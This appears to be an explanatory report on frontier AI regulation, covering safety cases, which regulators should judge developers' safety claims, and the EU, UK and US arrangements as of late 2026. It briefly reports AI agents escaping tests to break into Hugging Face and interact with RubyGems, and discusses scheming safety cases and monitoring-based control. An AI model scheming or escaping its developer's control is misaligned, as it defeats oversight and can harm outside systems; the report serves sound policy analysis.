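# Which regulator should assess frontier AI systems, and for how long safety claims must hold

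## Safety claims, safety cases and the bodies that judge them

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI system at or near the most advanced capability level of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build such systems, test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and then decide whether to release them. A company that releases a model on the basis of these tests makes a safety claim, which is a conclusion it asks others to accept, such as that the model's risk stays below a stated level. Several governments now want someone other than the developer to examine these claims, but they have not settled who should do it or how long a claim must stay true. Duration matters because people keep finding new ways to use and misuse a model long after testing ends.

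Some definitions of frontier AI depend on danger as well as capability. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) counted a model as frontier AI if it was highly capable, adaptable to many tasks, and could have abilities that pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" brings a model under the definition before anyone has found a dangerous ability in it. They left out narrow tools, such as a program that only predicts how toxic a molecule is, and thought more targeted rules would suit those better.

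A single frontier model serves many fields because of how developers train and sell it. They first train it to predict the next word or part of a word in an enormous range of text and code, and the resulting abilities carry over to translation, programming, question answering and other tasks. They then offer the model through channels that are not specific to any industry, including chatbots, downloadable weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software send requests to the model.

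Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, describe a hypothetical company that makes robots that operate alongside people and wants a frontier coding agent to write their software. Any injury would happen on a factory floor, which a machinery regulator oversees, but the cause might lie in a general-purpose model that the company did not build. To argue that its robots are safe, the company would need a safety argument for the model as a component. Barrett and colleagues found that frontier developers do not supply one.

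### The four parts of a safety case

The robot maker lacks a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. A system counts as unsafe until its developer makes that argument convincingly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Regulators elsewhere had mostly checked whether a plant followed fixed design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave operators little reason to think through the safety of the whole system, and more industries turned to safety cases.

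In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues divided a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketched what each might contain for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters.

The scope of a safety case sets the conditions under which its argument holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model through an API, and an AI assistant monitors the traffic and reports suspected violations to a staff member. If the developer later publishes the weights or stops the monitoring, the argument no longer covers the system. The scope can also include a time limit (Buhl and colleagues give two years as an example), and the sketch leaves a margin for later gains in capability.

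Objectives define what counts as "safe enough". The imaginary developer must show that the system has a probability below 10⁻⁷ a year, or one in ten million, of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Other industries often set an upper limit on risk and require operators below it to take every reasonably practicable measure, unless the risk is low enough that nothing further is needed. An objective can also be a comparison, such as requiring a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a human driver. Buhl and colleagues offered the one-in-ten-million figure as an illustration and expected early AI safety cases to use looser objectives, such as keeping the model below certain capability thresholds.

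Arguments connect the objective to the evidence, and Buhl and colleagues describe four kinds:

- inability: the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it tries;
- control: safeguards would stop it from causing harm;
- trustworthiness: the model reliably does not use its abilities harmfully;
- deference: other AI systems have verified that it will not cause serious harm.

The 2024 sketch used an inability argument, and Buhl and colleagues warned that such arguments would stop working as models improved. OpenAI was already relying on control in late 2026. It explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend) to prevent harm during training, so it depends heavily on sealed computing environments and monitoring.

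Evidence is the observable material that supports the argument, such as test results and the code that produced them, reports from outside experts who tried to break the safeguards, and forecasts of how far users might extend the model's abilities. A reviewer has to ask whether each item is relevant to the claim, and should rerun some of the tests.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Its first premise was that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of the two. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers accepted that the argument was unusually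 explicit but disputed its first premise. A faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a bad code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 cost more than $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, only access to a privileged system and a failure of ordinary controls. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss is below that threshold, which weakens it as a counterexample, but the CrowdStrike failure exceeds it, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

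Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that much of the work on frontier AI begins with a finished model and infers safety from a failure to find problems in tests. Safety engineers instead build up a safety case from the first design decisions until the system's retirement. They trust an aircraft because of choices made throughout its design, and test flights are one part of the argument. Buhl and colleagues did describe the safety case as a living document that starts during development, so the dispute is more about what developers actually write than about the ideal. The objection also matters for assessors, since a body that first sees a model a few weeks before release cannot examine decisions the developer made a year earlier.

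### Safety cases in use in 2026

Developers have adopted safety cases unevenly. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties them to "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model without extra safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google uses a safety case to help assess the risk that remains after safeguards. Google considers a model that stays below all the levels acceptable without a safety case. Google DeepMind (2025) had earlier said that when a model reaches a level, staff write the safety case, a corporate governance body reviews it, and general release follows only if that body approves. The outside reviewers of the Gemini safety case could not tell whether it had informed the release decision or was only research.

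OpenAI has moved the requirement earlier. Its post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. This partly meets the objection from safety engineering. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. By 18 November it reported that it had introduced safety cases and had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

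In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve a safety case before it licenses the operator, but regulators rarely ask frontier AI developers for one. The US state laws surveyed in Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* impose lighter duties. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Federal safeguards remain largely voluntary. The European Union has a binding AI Act and a Code of Practice that covers model evaluation and risk management, which the European Commission was due to start enforcing in August 2026, according to METR, which evaluates AI models. Australia announced plans on 10 November for mandatory protections and a new regulator, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety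 And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has yet to publish draft legislation. The UK has no statute for frontier AI safety. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of safety evidence before release as one of ten critical gaps.

A regulator has reason to prefer safety cases to fixed rules because rules date quickly when the technology changes every few months, and because developers know far more about their models than officials do, so it makes sense for developers to do the explaining. But safety cases are harder to check than rules because they require judgement, which leaves room for error and for favours to industry. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. They conclude from other industries that the method depends on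 a capable reviewer, without whom errors and confirmation bias go undetected.

### Five regulatory tasks

Regulating a frontier model involves several jobs that need different skills and powers. Anderljung and colleagues named three building blocks: setting standards, giving regulators a view into development, and securing compliance. Dividing the work into five tasks makes it easier to see who does what. For example, Anthropic's draft federal bill, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would spread these tasks over at least five parties.

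| Task | What it involves | Who would hold it under the draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Fixing how much risk is too much and what developers must show | Congress, through the statute |
| Testing | Measuring what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold | The developer |
| Judging the argument | Deciding whether the evidence supports the safety claim | Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce |
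| Deciding on release | Permitting, restricting or stopping release | The developer, unless a federal judge halts the model |
| Enforcing afterwards | Watching for breaches and incidents and acting on them | The Department of Commerce, by asking that judge for an order |

Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The bill is an early private draft and one of several competing proposals.

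The evaluators in this scheme are assessors. An assessor examines safety claims and may or may not have the power to act on the results. A decision-maker can permit, restrict or stop development or release. The evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, but they would have no decision-making power.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is in a similar position today. It tests frontier models, but says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to mandate requirements for developers. The Commons committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when a public body's assessment of a model differs from the company's own. The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation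 and Standards for Super Intelligence. It also assesses models. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the government has largely trusted the industry to police itself.

The same split between assessing and deciding exists inside companies. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), describes OpenAI's guidelines, under which a colleague from outside the group that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and prepares a dissent report. The case then goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the training run. Though their roles are separate, the dissenter and the leaders all work for the developer. In other settings one body does both jobs. A nuclear regulator, for example, reviews a safety case and then grants or refuses the licence.

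Separating the roles protects the assessor from pressure over the outcome, but a board member, minister or judge who acts on someone else's assessment still has to understand it. Barrett and colleagues argue that a good safety case used to be fair evidence that its writers understood the system, but that haste and AI-generated documents have weakened that evidence. They propose that decision-makers sign a statement of what they understand, what remains unclear and whether the gap matters, backed by tests of their ability to explain, predict and challenge the case. Barrett and colleagues have designed such tests but have not yet tried them on decision-makers.

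### The two questions

The first question is which body should judge a frontier developer's safety claim. The candidates are an existing sector regulator (responsible for one field of use, such as medicines, aviation or finance), a specialist AI regulator (responsible for AI models or their developers in any field), a security agency, and a private assessor under public supervision. The second question is what period the claim must cover, which could range from the 30 days of a review to the whole lifetime of weights that anyone can download. The length of an approval is only one of several meanings of "period" here.

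Which body should assess a model depends on how long its approval lasts, and vice versa. If an approval lapses after 30 days, the assessor must be able to repeat its work every month. The review of the Gemini case gives some idea of the workload. Six people, each working about one day a week, took three months to review a single argument about a single kind of risk. Doing the same work in 30 days would take about four people working full-time, for one model from one developer. A short approval therefore needs a body with standing access to the model and staff who already know it. A long approval avoids this repetition but needs much stronger evidence at the start, because the safety claim has to hold up under new uses and new methods of attack. Models with published weights are the hardest case because the developer cannot recall the copies, so withdrawing approval would achieve little if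 the body found a flaw a year later.

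## Sector regulators, a general regulator or a specialist AI regulator

A government that wants someone other than the developer to judge a safety claim can use an existing sector or general regulator, or set up a specialist AI regulator. Sector regulators include Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which oversees medicines and medical devices. General regulators enforce one kind of law, such as consumer protection, competition or product safety, in every industry. The UK has relied on sector regulators since 2023 and the European Union has created a specialist, so there is now some experience of both.

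### The argument for sector regulators

Supporters of sector regulators argue that AI harms people through particular uses, such as when a bank's software turns down a sound borrower or a hospital's software misses a tumour. A health regulator knows how often radiologists miss tumours unaided, who checks their work and what error rate a health service can tolerate, so it can judge whether a system is safe enough for the job. Sector regulators also already have inspectors and legal powers. On this view, a new AI agency would duplicate their work while knowing less about each sector.

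Some harm, however, originates before a model is put to use. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a tendency to deceive would enter a model during training, and that the people who later use the model could do little to detect it and might even be its victims. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, recounts that in July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, while OpenAI was testing them. No bank or hospital was involved. Defenders of sector regulation can answer that such incidents are rare and that most AI use falls within some regulated field. That is a good reason to keep sector regulators at work in those fields, but none of them is responsible for preventing a similar break-in.

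A sector regulator's knowledge of how a system is used also helps less when the fault lies in the model. A medical regulator can count a system's mistakes, but it rarely sees how the developer trained the model or what the safety tests found. It could refuse to approve a hospital product until the manufacturer obtained that evidence from the developer. That approach depends on the manufacturer's bargaining power, which may be as weak as that of the robot maker in Barrett and colleagues' example.

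Existing powers stop at the edge of each sector. Lord Birt, a member of the House of Lords, complained that Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers only 12 sectors of national infrastructure and leaves out much of the economy, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. If all 12 sectors adopt the same AI model, either all 12 regulators must assess it or 11 must rely on one regulator's assessment. Shared principles, which the UK tried, can at least make the 12 assessments consistent.

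### Britain's regulators and the AI Security Institute

In a white paper of March 2023, the British government set out five principles for AI: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. It asked existing regulators to apply them within their own remits. It created no new regulator and, at first, no legal duty to follow the principles. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee endorsed this approach a year later in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. But the principles did not make any regulator responsible for judging whether a frontier model was safe. In June 2026 a speaker in a Lords debate was still asking ministers to put the principles into law (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*).

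The AI Security Institute does part of that task. Its more than 100 technical specialists test advanced models, and ministers want it because the government cannot rely solely on developers to assess the risks, as Narayan (2026), the AI minister, put it in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. The October budget gave it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute has no power to demand a model, so its access depends on the goodwill of developers and the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the US from seeing frontier models for a time, and that the institute had resumed testing by October, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

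Two parliamentary committees want stronger oversight of AI. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body with powers over the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee followed with a detailed plan, described in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Under this plan, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate statutory regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, prohibit deployment and suspend services. The committee had heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves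 whether they meet them.

The government has moved more slowly. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. A week later ministers tabled an amendment on AI incidents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, leaving the detail to consultation and secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

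Commentators disagree about how far the amendment goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as granting very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Miller, in *Cyber security*, complains that it only lets the government gather information after someone loses oversight or control of an AI agent, and that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Both could be right if the power is broad but can be used only after an incident. It would then help officials investigate a failure but would not let them judge a safety claim before release.

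Ministers have so far rejected a single regulator. At the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. In December 2026, an institute scientist who found a model too dangerous to release could warn the developer and the minister, but the UK had no frontier AI law that allowed either the scientist or the minister to block its release.

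### The argument for a specialist

A general-purpose model has no single sector. The same weights may answer a patient's question and write a bank's software, and a flaw in them will show up in both places. A specialist AI regulator can examine the weights once for all sectors. The objection is that the weights have no fixed level of safety. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that safety usually depends on the systems and processes around a model, which is also why a safety case needs a scope. A specialist would therefore have to judge a model together with its developer's safeguards, but could still let sector regulators decide whether the result is good enough for a hospital ward or a trading floor.

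The more practical consideration is that skilled testers are scarce. If Britain divided the AI Security Institute's hundred or so specialists among 12 sector regulators, each would get about eight. Judging by the workload of the Gemini review, eight people could not keep up with several developers who each release a few models a year. The 12 teams would also often repeat one another's tests.

This argument shows that a country should pool its testers, but not that it needs a specialist AI regulator, because a pooled testing service can advise sector regulators without becoming a regulator itself. A specialist regulator may also grow too close to the companies it oversees. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten firms developing frontier systems in the US, so its staff would deal with the same few companies every week and may have worked for them or hope to. A sector regulator's staff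 face similar temptations, but no single AI company is likely to dominate their work.

A body that deals with every developer can also compare them, and notice when two companies have had the same kind of accident or when one applies a looser threshold than the rest. To do so it needs prompt and honest reports, which the EU's specialist body has had trouble getting.

### The EU AI Office in its first months of enforcement

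The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act of 2024. Their obligations began in August 2025, but the Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict a model on the EU market, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

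The EU has not put everything in one place. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describe this division:

| What the rules cover | Who enforces them |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office |
| AI systems made by the company that made the underlying model | AI Office |
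| AI systems built into very large online platforms or search engines | AI Office |
| Other AI systems | National authorities |
| AI systems that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The AI Omnibus, an amending package, postponed sector-type rules but left the Office's main powers unchanged. Obligations for high-risk AI systems were moved to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while the package was still under negotiation that the delay did not affect the powers over general-purpose models. The EU's specialist regulator has therefore started work well before much of the use-based regime meant to operate alongside it.

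The Office is small for what it has to do. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. A later report, The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, put the total at around 125. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank that Lawfare cites, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030, more than twice the 72 working on compliance and safety in the official's count.

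It used its powers within the first month. In late August it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It also asked more than 30 companies to explain why summaries of their training data were missing. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself.

The Commission then found that it knew little about AI accidents. It acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to report an incident in May in which its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters in Lisbon in November that companies do file incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know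 what their agents are doing (ECO, 2026, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU, and reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

By early December the Commission had publicly acknowledged only requests for information. People who spoke to Bloomberg for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said it planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Four months is too short to call this a failure, and the Office has obtained answers that a voluntary body might not have. But it has not yet shown publicly that it can examine a developer's safety argument and reject it. According to an open letter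 that Uuk summarises, the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations, for example on evaluation results.

Legal powers did not secure timely access either. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of US export control orders. The British institute, which has no such powers, faced a similar obstacle. In any country that does not host the developers, an assessor's access depends partly on diplomacy, so a statute alone cannot guarantee it.

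### General regulators

A general regulator can act quickly because its powers already cover AI companies, as they do all companies. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched, and OpenAI withdrew the service there for about four weeks. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into X over its Grok chatbot under the Digital Services Act, a law about online platforms, seven months before it could enforce the AI Act against model providers. General regulators can also impose heavier penalties. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaches of consumer law without going to court first.

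These powers cover only the wrongs that each law describes. The Italian order concerned personal data, and the Grok investigation followed sexually explicit images. Neither authority was examining whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Consumer law protects buyers, but the victims of a severe AI accident may never have bought anything. Defenders of consumer law can reply that a large fine makes companies careful about harms that nobody has listed. This is plausible for harms that a company could pay for, but much less plausible for a catastrophe whose damages would exceed its assets.

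General regulators also lack technical depth. A competition authority may employ good data scientists, but it has little reason to keep a team that can search a frontier model for hidden abilities. It could borrow a team from a testing institute, but developers who now show that institute unreleased models might then show it less, because its findings could end up in an enforcement case. A general regulator is best at acting quickly on clear wrongdoing, such as a false claim about what a model can do, and would find it much harder to judge whether a model's risk stays below a stated level.

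### Regulating the developer

The arguments so far have been about regulating models or their uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, propose regulating the company instead. Their illustrative statute would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It would regulate the company's training, testing, security and internal practices as a whole.

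Triggers that apply regulation according to a model's properties can miss capable models. Legislators have usually set the threshold by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and a 2024 Californian bill used 10²⁶. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computation when a user asked a question, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models at coding. o1-mini almost certainly fell below California's proposed threshold. Counting operations also raises questions such as whether to include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer restarted. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would be worse in one way, since a developer could stay outside the law by not testing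 for them.

Triggers based on use, by contrast, cover too much. A 2025 Texas bill would have regulated any AI with a material effect on decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an impact assessment under the bill, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

Their positive case is an analogy with finance. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve drugs one by one. But a bank's failure can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, so regulators supervise the bank. They think a frontier developer is more like the bank, because its models depend on continuous monitoring and some risks do not come from any model. For example, a spy might steal a training method, or an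 employee might sabotage a safety system. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin whom Soares interviewed, identified a related weakness in powers that attach to a model: a provider can say it has shut the model down and is now using a different one.

The analogy holds best for models that a developer runs on its own computers. A model with published weights is more like the drug, because the developer can do little to make the copies safer after release. A spending threshold would also miss a small firm that downloads a powerful model and removes its safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not offer their scheme as the only form of AI regulation, and they accept that a legislature may need to adjust the trigger. They expect it to need fewer adjustments than a model-based trigger because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models.

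Entity-based regulation determines whom the law covers but not which body should supervise them. In practice it strengthens the case for a specialist regulator, because the supervisor has to know about a developer's security, staff vetting and internal use of AI all year round, and no sector regulator has reason to. The AI Office already covers both a company's models and the AI systems it builds on them, which is part of what such a specialist would do.

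### Promotion and safety in one body

Governments often ask the same officials to promote AI companies' growth and regulate their safety. Similarly, a 1954 law directed the US Atomic Energy Commission to encourage a private nuclear power industry and regulate its safety. At public hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, some of the commission's own experts voiced doubts its leaders had previously played down. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving its licensing and safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research and development to another agency.

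The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited staff and habits from its predecessor, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced it. Later critics accused it of excessive caution, and in 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not needlessly limit nuclear energy. A body with only a safety mandate gets the blame for accidents and little credit for useful reactors, so it has a reason to be slow to approve them.

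Britain had a similar arrangement for offshore oil, where the Department of Energy issued licences, wanted the oil produced, and also inspected the platforms. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. A department inspector had visited it the month before. Lord Cullen's public inquiry judged such inspections too superficial to test how the operator managed safety. It recommended moving the work to the Health and Safety Executive, which took over in 1991.

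Piper Alpha is weaker evidence for a separate AI regulator than it looks, though supporters often cite it. Britain introduced offshore safety cases in 1992, at almost the same time as it changed the regulator, so later improvements can't be credited to the new regulator alone. The new regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, was also a general one, responsible for workplaces of nearly every kind. It took on the job with a specialist offshore division and experience of reviewing safety reports from hazardous plants on land. A government could copy that arrangement by placing a well-staffed AI division inside an established safety regulator.

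The AI Office still combines the two aims. Its new lead scientific adviser supports work on innovation and adoption as well as model testing, and the Office reports on its innovation work alongside its enforcement. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, has asked the Commission to guarantee the Office's operational independence. Ministers must weigh growth against safety in any case, and the Cabinet committee that Burnham announced will consider both. The danger is greater among the officials below them, who may soften a technical finding because a colleague is courting the company concerned.

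The British committee's plan separates testing from enforcement, which neither the nuclear nor the offshore reform did. The AI Security Institute sees unreleased models because developers choose to show them, and developers might be less open with a body that could fine them. But a regulator that runs no tests of its own would still need many technical staff to understand other people's results well enough to defend a ban in court.

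### Three hard cases

When a general chatbot gives medical advice, the medical regulator knows most about the harm but may have no jurisdiction. Medical device law generally depends on the purpose the maker declares, and the maker of a general chatbot declares no medical purpose, even if many patients consult it. If a hospital buys a diagnostic product built on the same model, the regulator has a clear role. A consumer authority could act sooner against the general chatbot, but mainly over misleading claims. In the EU, the AI Office oversees a chatbot whose maker also built the model. The rules now in force for such systems require little more than telling users that they are talking to an AI, and wrong medical advice is not among the large-scale risks the Commission lists for the most advanced models. A specialist AI regulator would need doctors to tell it what rate of error to allow. The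 medical regulator should set that standard, with help from specialist testers, but legislators would first have to extend its remit from declared purposes to foreseeable ones.

No sector regulator is well placed to assess a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Safety inspectors oversee laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, but a terrorist would work outside the licensing system. A consumer authority would not help, because no customer has been misled, and a claim for damages after an epidemic comes too late to prevent the harm. This is the best case for a specialist AI regulator, and the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address biological risks. The specialist would need biologists with security clearance, because the results of testing how far a model can help a user towards a weapon are themselves dangerous.

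Testing models one at a time may not be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own test while the pair poses a serious risk, so the assessor has to look at everything the developer holds. If a foreign model's weights have been published, even a specialist regulator with full legal powers can do little except warn people and strengthen other defences.

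A company might use its best model only internally, for research or to trade on financial markets. A financial regulator could police the trading, but research belongs to no regulated sector, and a consumer authority would have no product to examine. A specialist AI regulator's powers over such models are also uncertain. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation, built on concepts such as placing a product on the market, and that applying its powers to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, say that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The Commission replies that a provider's duties run from the start of a large training run until the model is retired, and that it can enforce them from the testing phase if a loss of control affects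 the EU's internal market.

Even on its own reading of the law, the Commission seems able to take enforcement action over an unreleased model only after something has gone wrong. An entity-based law would avoid this problem because it would apply to a developer from the day its spending crossed the threshold, whether or not it released the model. The British committee wants safeguards during development for the same reason. The planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic may show how broadly the Commission can apply the present EU law. The Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the summer's break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

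## Which US agency assesses frontier AI, and which ones Congress might choose

Most frontier developers are American, so Washington rarely has to negotiate with another government to see a model, as London and Brussels do. But no federal law makes any agency responsible for judging a developer's safety claim. Several agencies do parts of the work under an executive order, voluntary agreements with companies, and powers that Congress created for other purposes. In December 2026 the five regulatory tasks fell as follows:

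| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Developers set their own risk limits; the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to qualify for federal review |
| Testing | Developers, plus CAISI and other federal agencies where a developer agrees |
| Judging the argument | No agency has a legal duty to do this |
| Deciding on release | The developer, although the government has intervened under export law |
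| Enforcing afterwards | State authorities, for breaches of state laws on disclosure and reporting |

### The June order and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order behind the federal review, on 2 June 2026. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge. The NSA, a Pentagon agency, intercepts foreign communications and protects military and intelligence networks. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian networks. The three must consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement body, which houses CAISI. The order does not mention CAISI itself.

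The three lead bodies first had to build a classified benchmark of how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom they choose together. This limited release may come well before the public one. A draft that Trump declined to sign in May had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

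By its own terms, the order cannot be read to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also attaches no consequence to a bad result, so a developer could submit a model, learn that it is dangerous and still release it. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not count as covered.

Keeping such a benchmark secret prevents developers from training a model to pass it, and attackers might learn something from the questions if they were public. But secrecy also prevents Congress and outside experts from checking whether the threshold is sensible. The government went further and kept the whole framework confidential. A White House official confirmed in early August that the framework was final, without describing its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official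 says*. A month later the administration had still not published it, and neither officials nor companies had to release results or even disclose that a review had taken place, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say that the company had submitted its Astra model. Without such a statement, the public cannot tell whether a model passed, did badly or was never seen by the government.

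### CAISI's agreements and how voluntary they are

CAISI began testing frontier models before the June order. By the spring it had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. That spring, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early access, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. CAISI's tests are broader than the classified benchmark because they cover chemical and biological risks as well as cyber ones.

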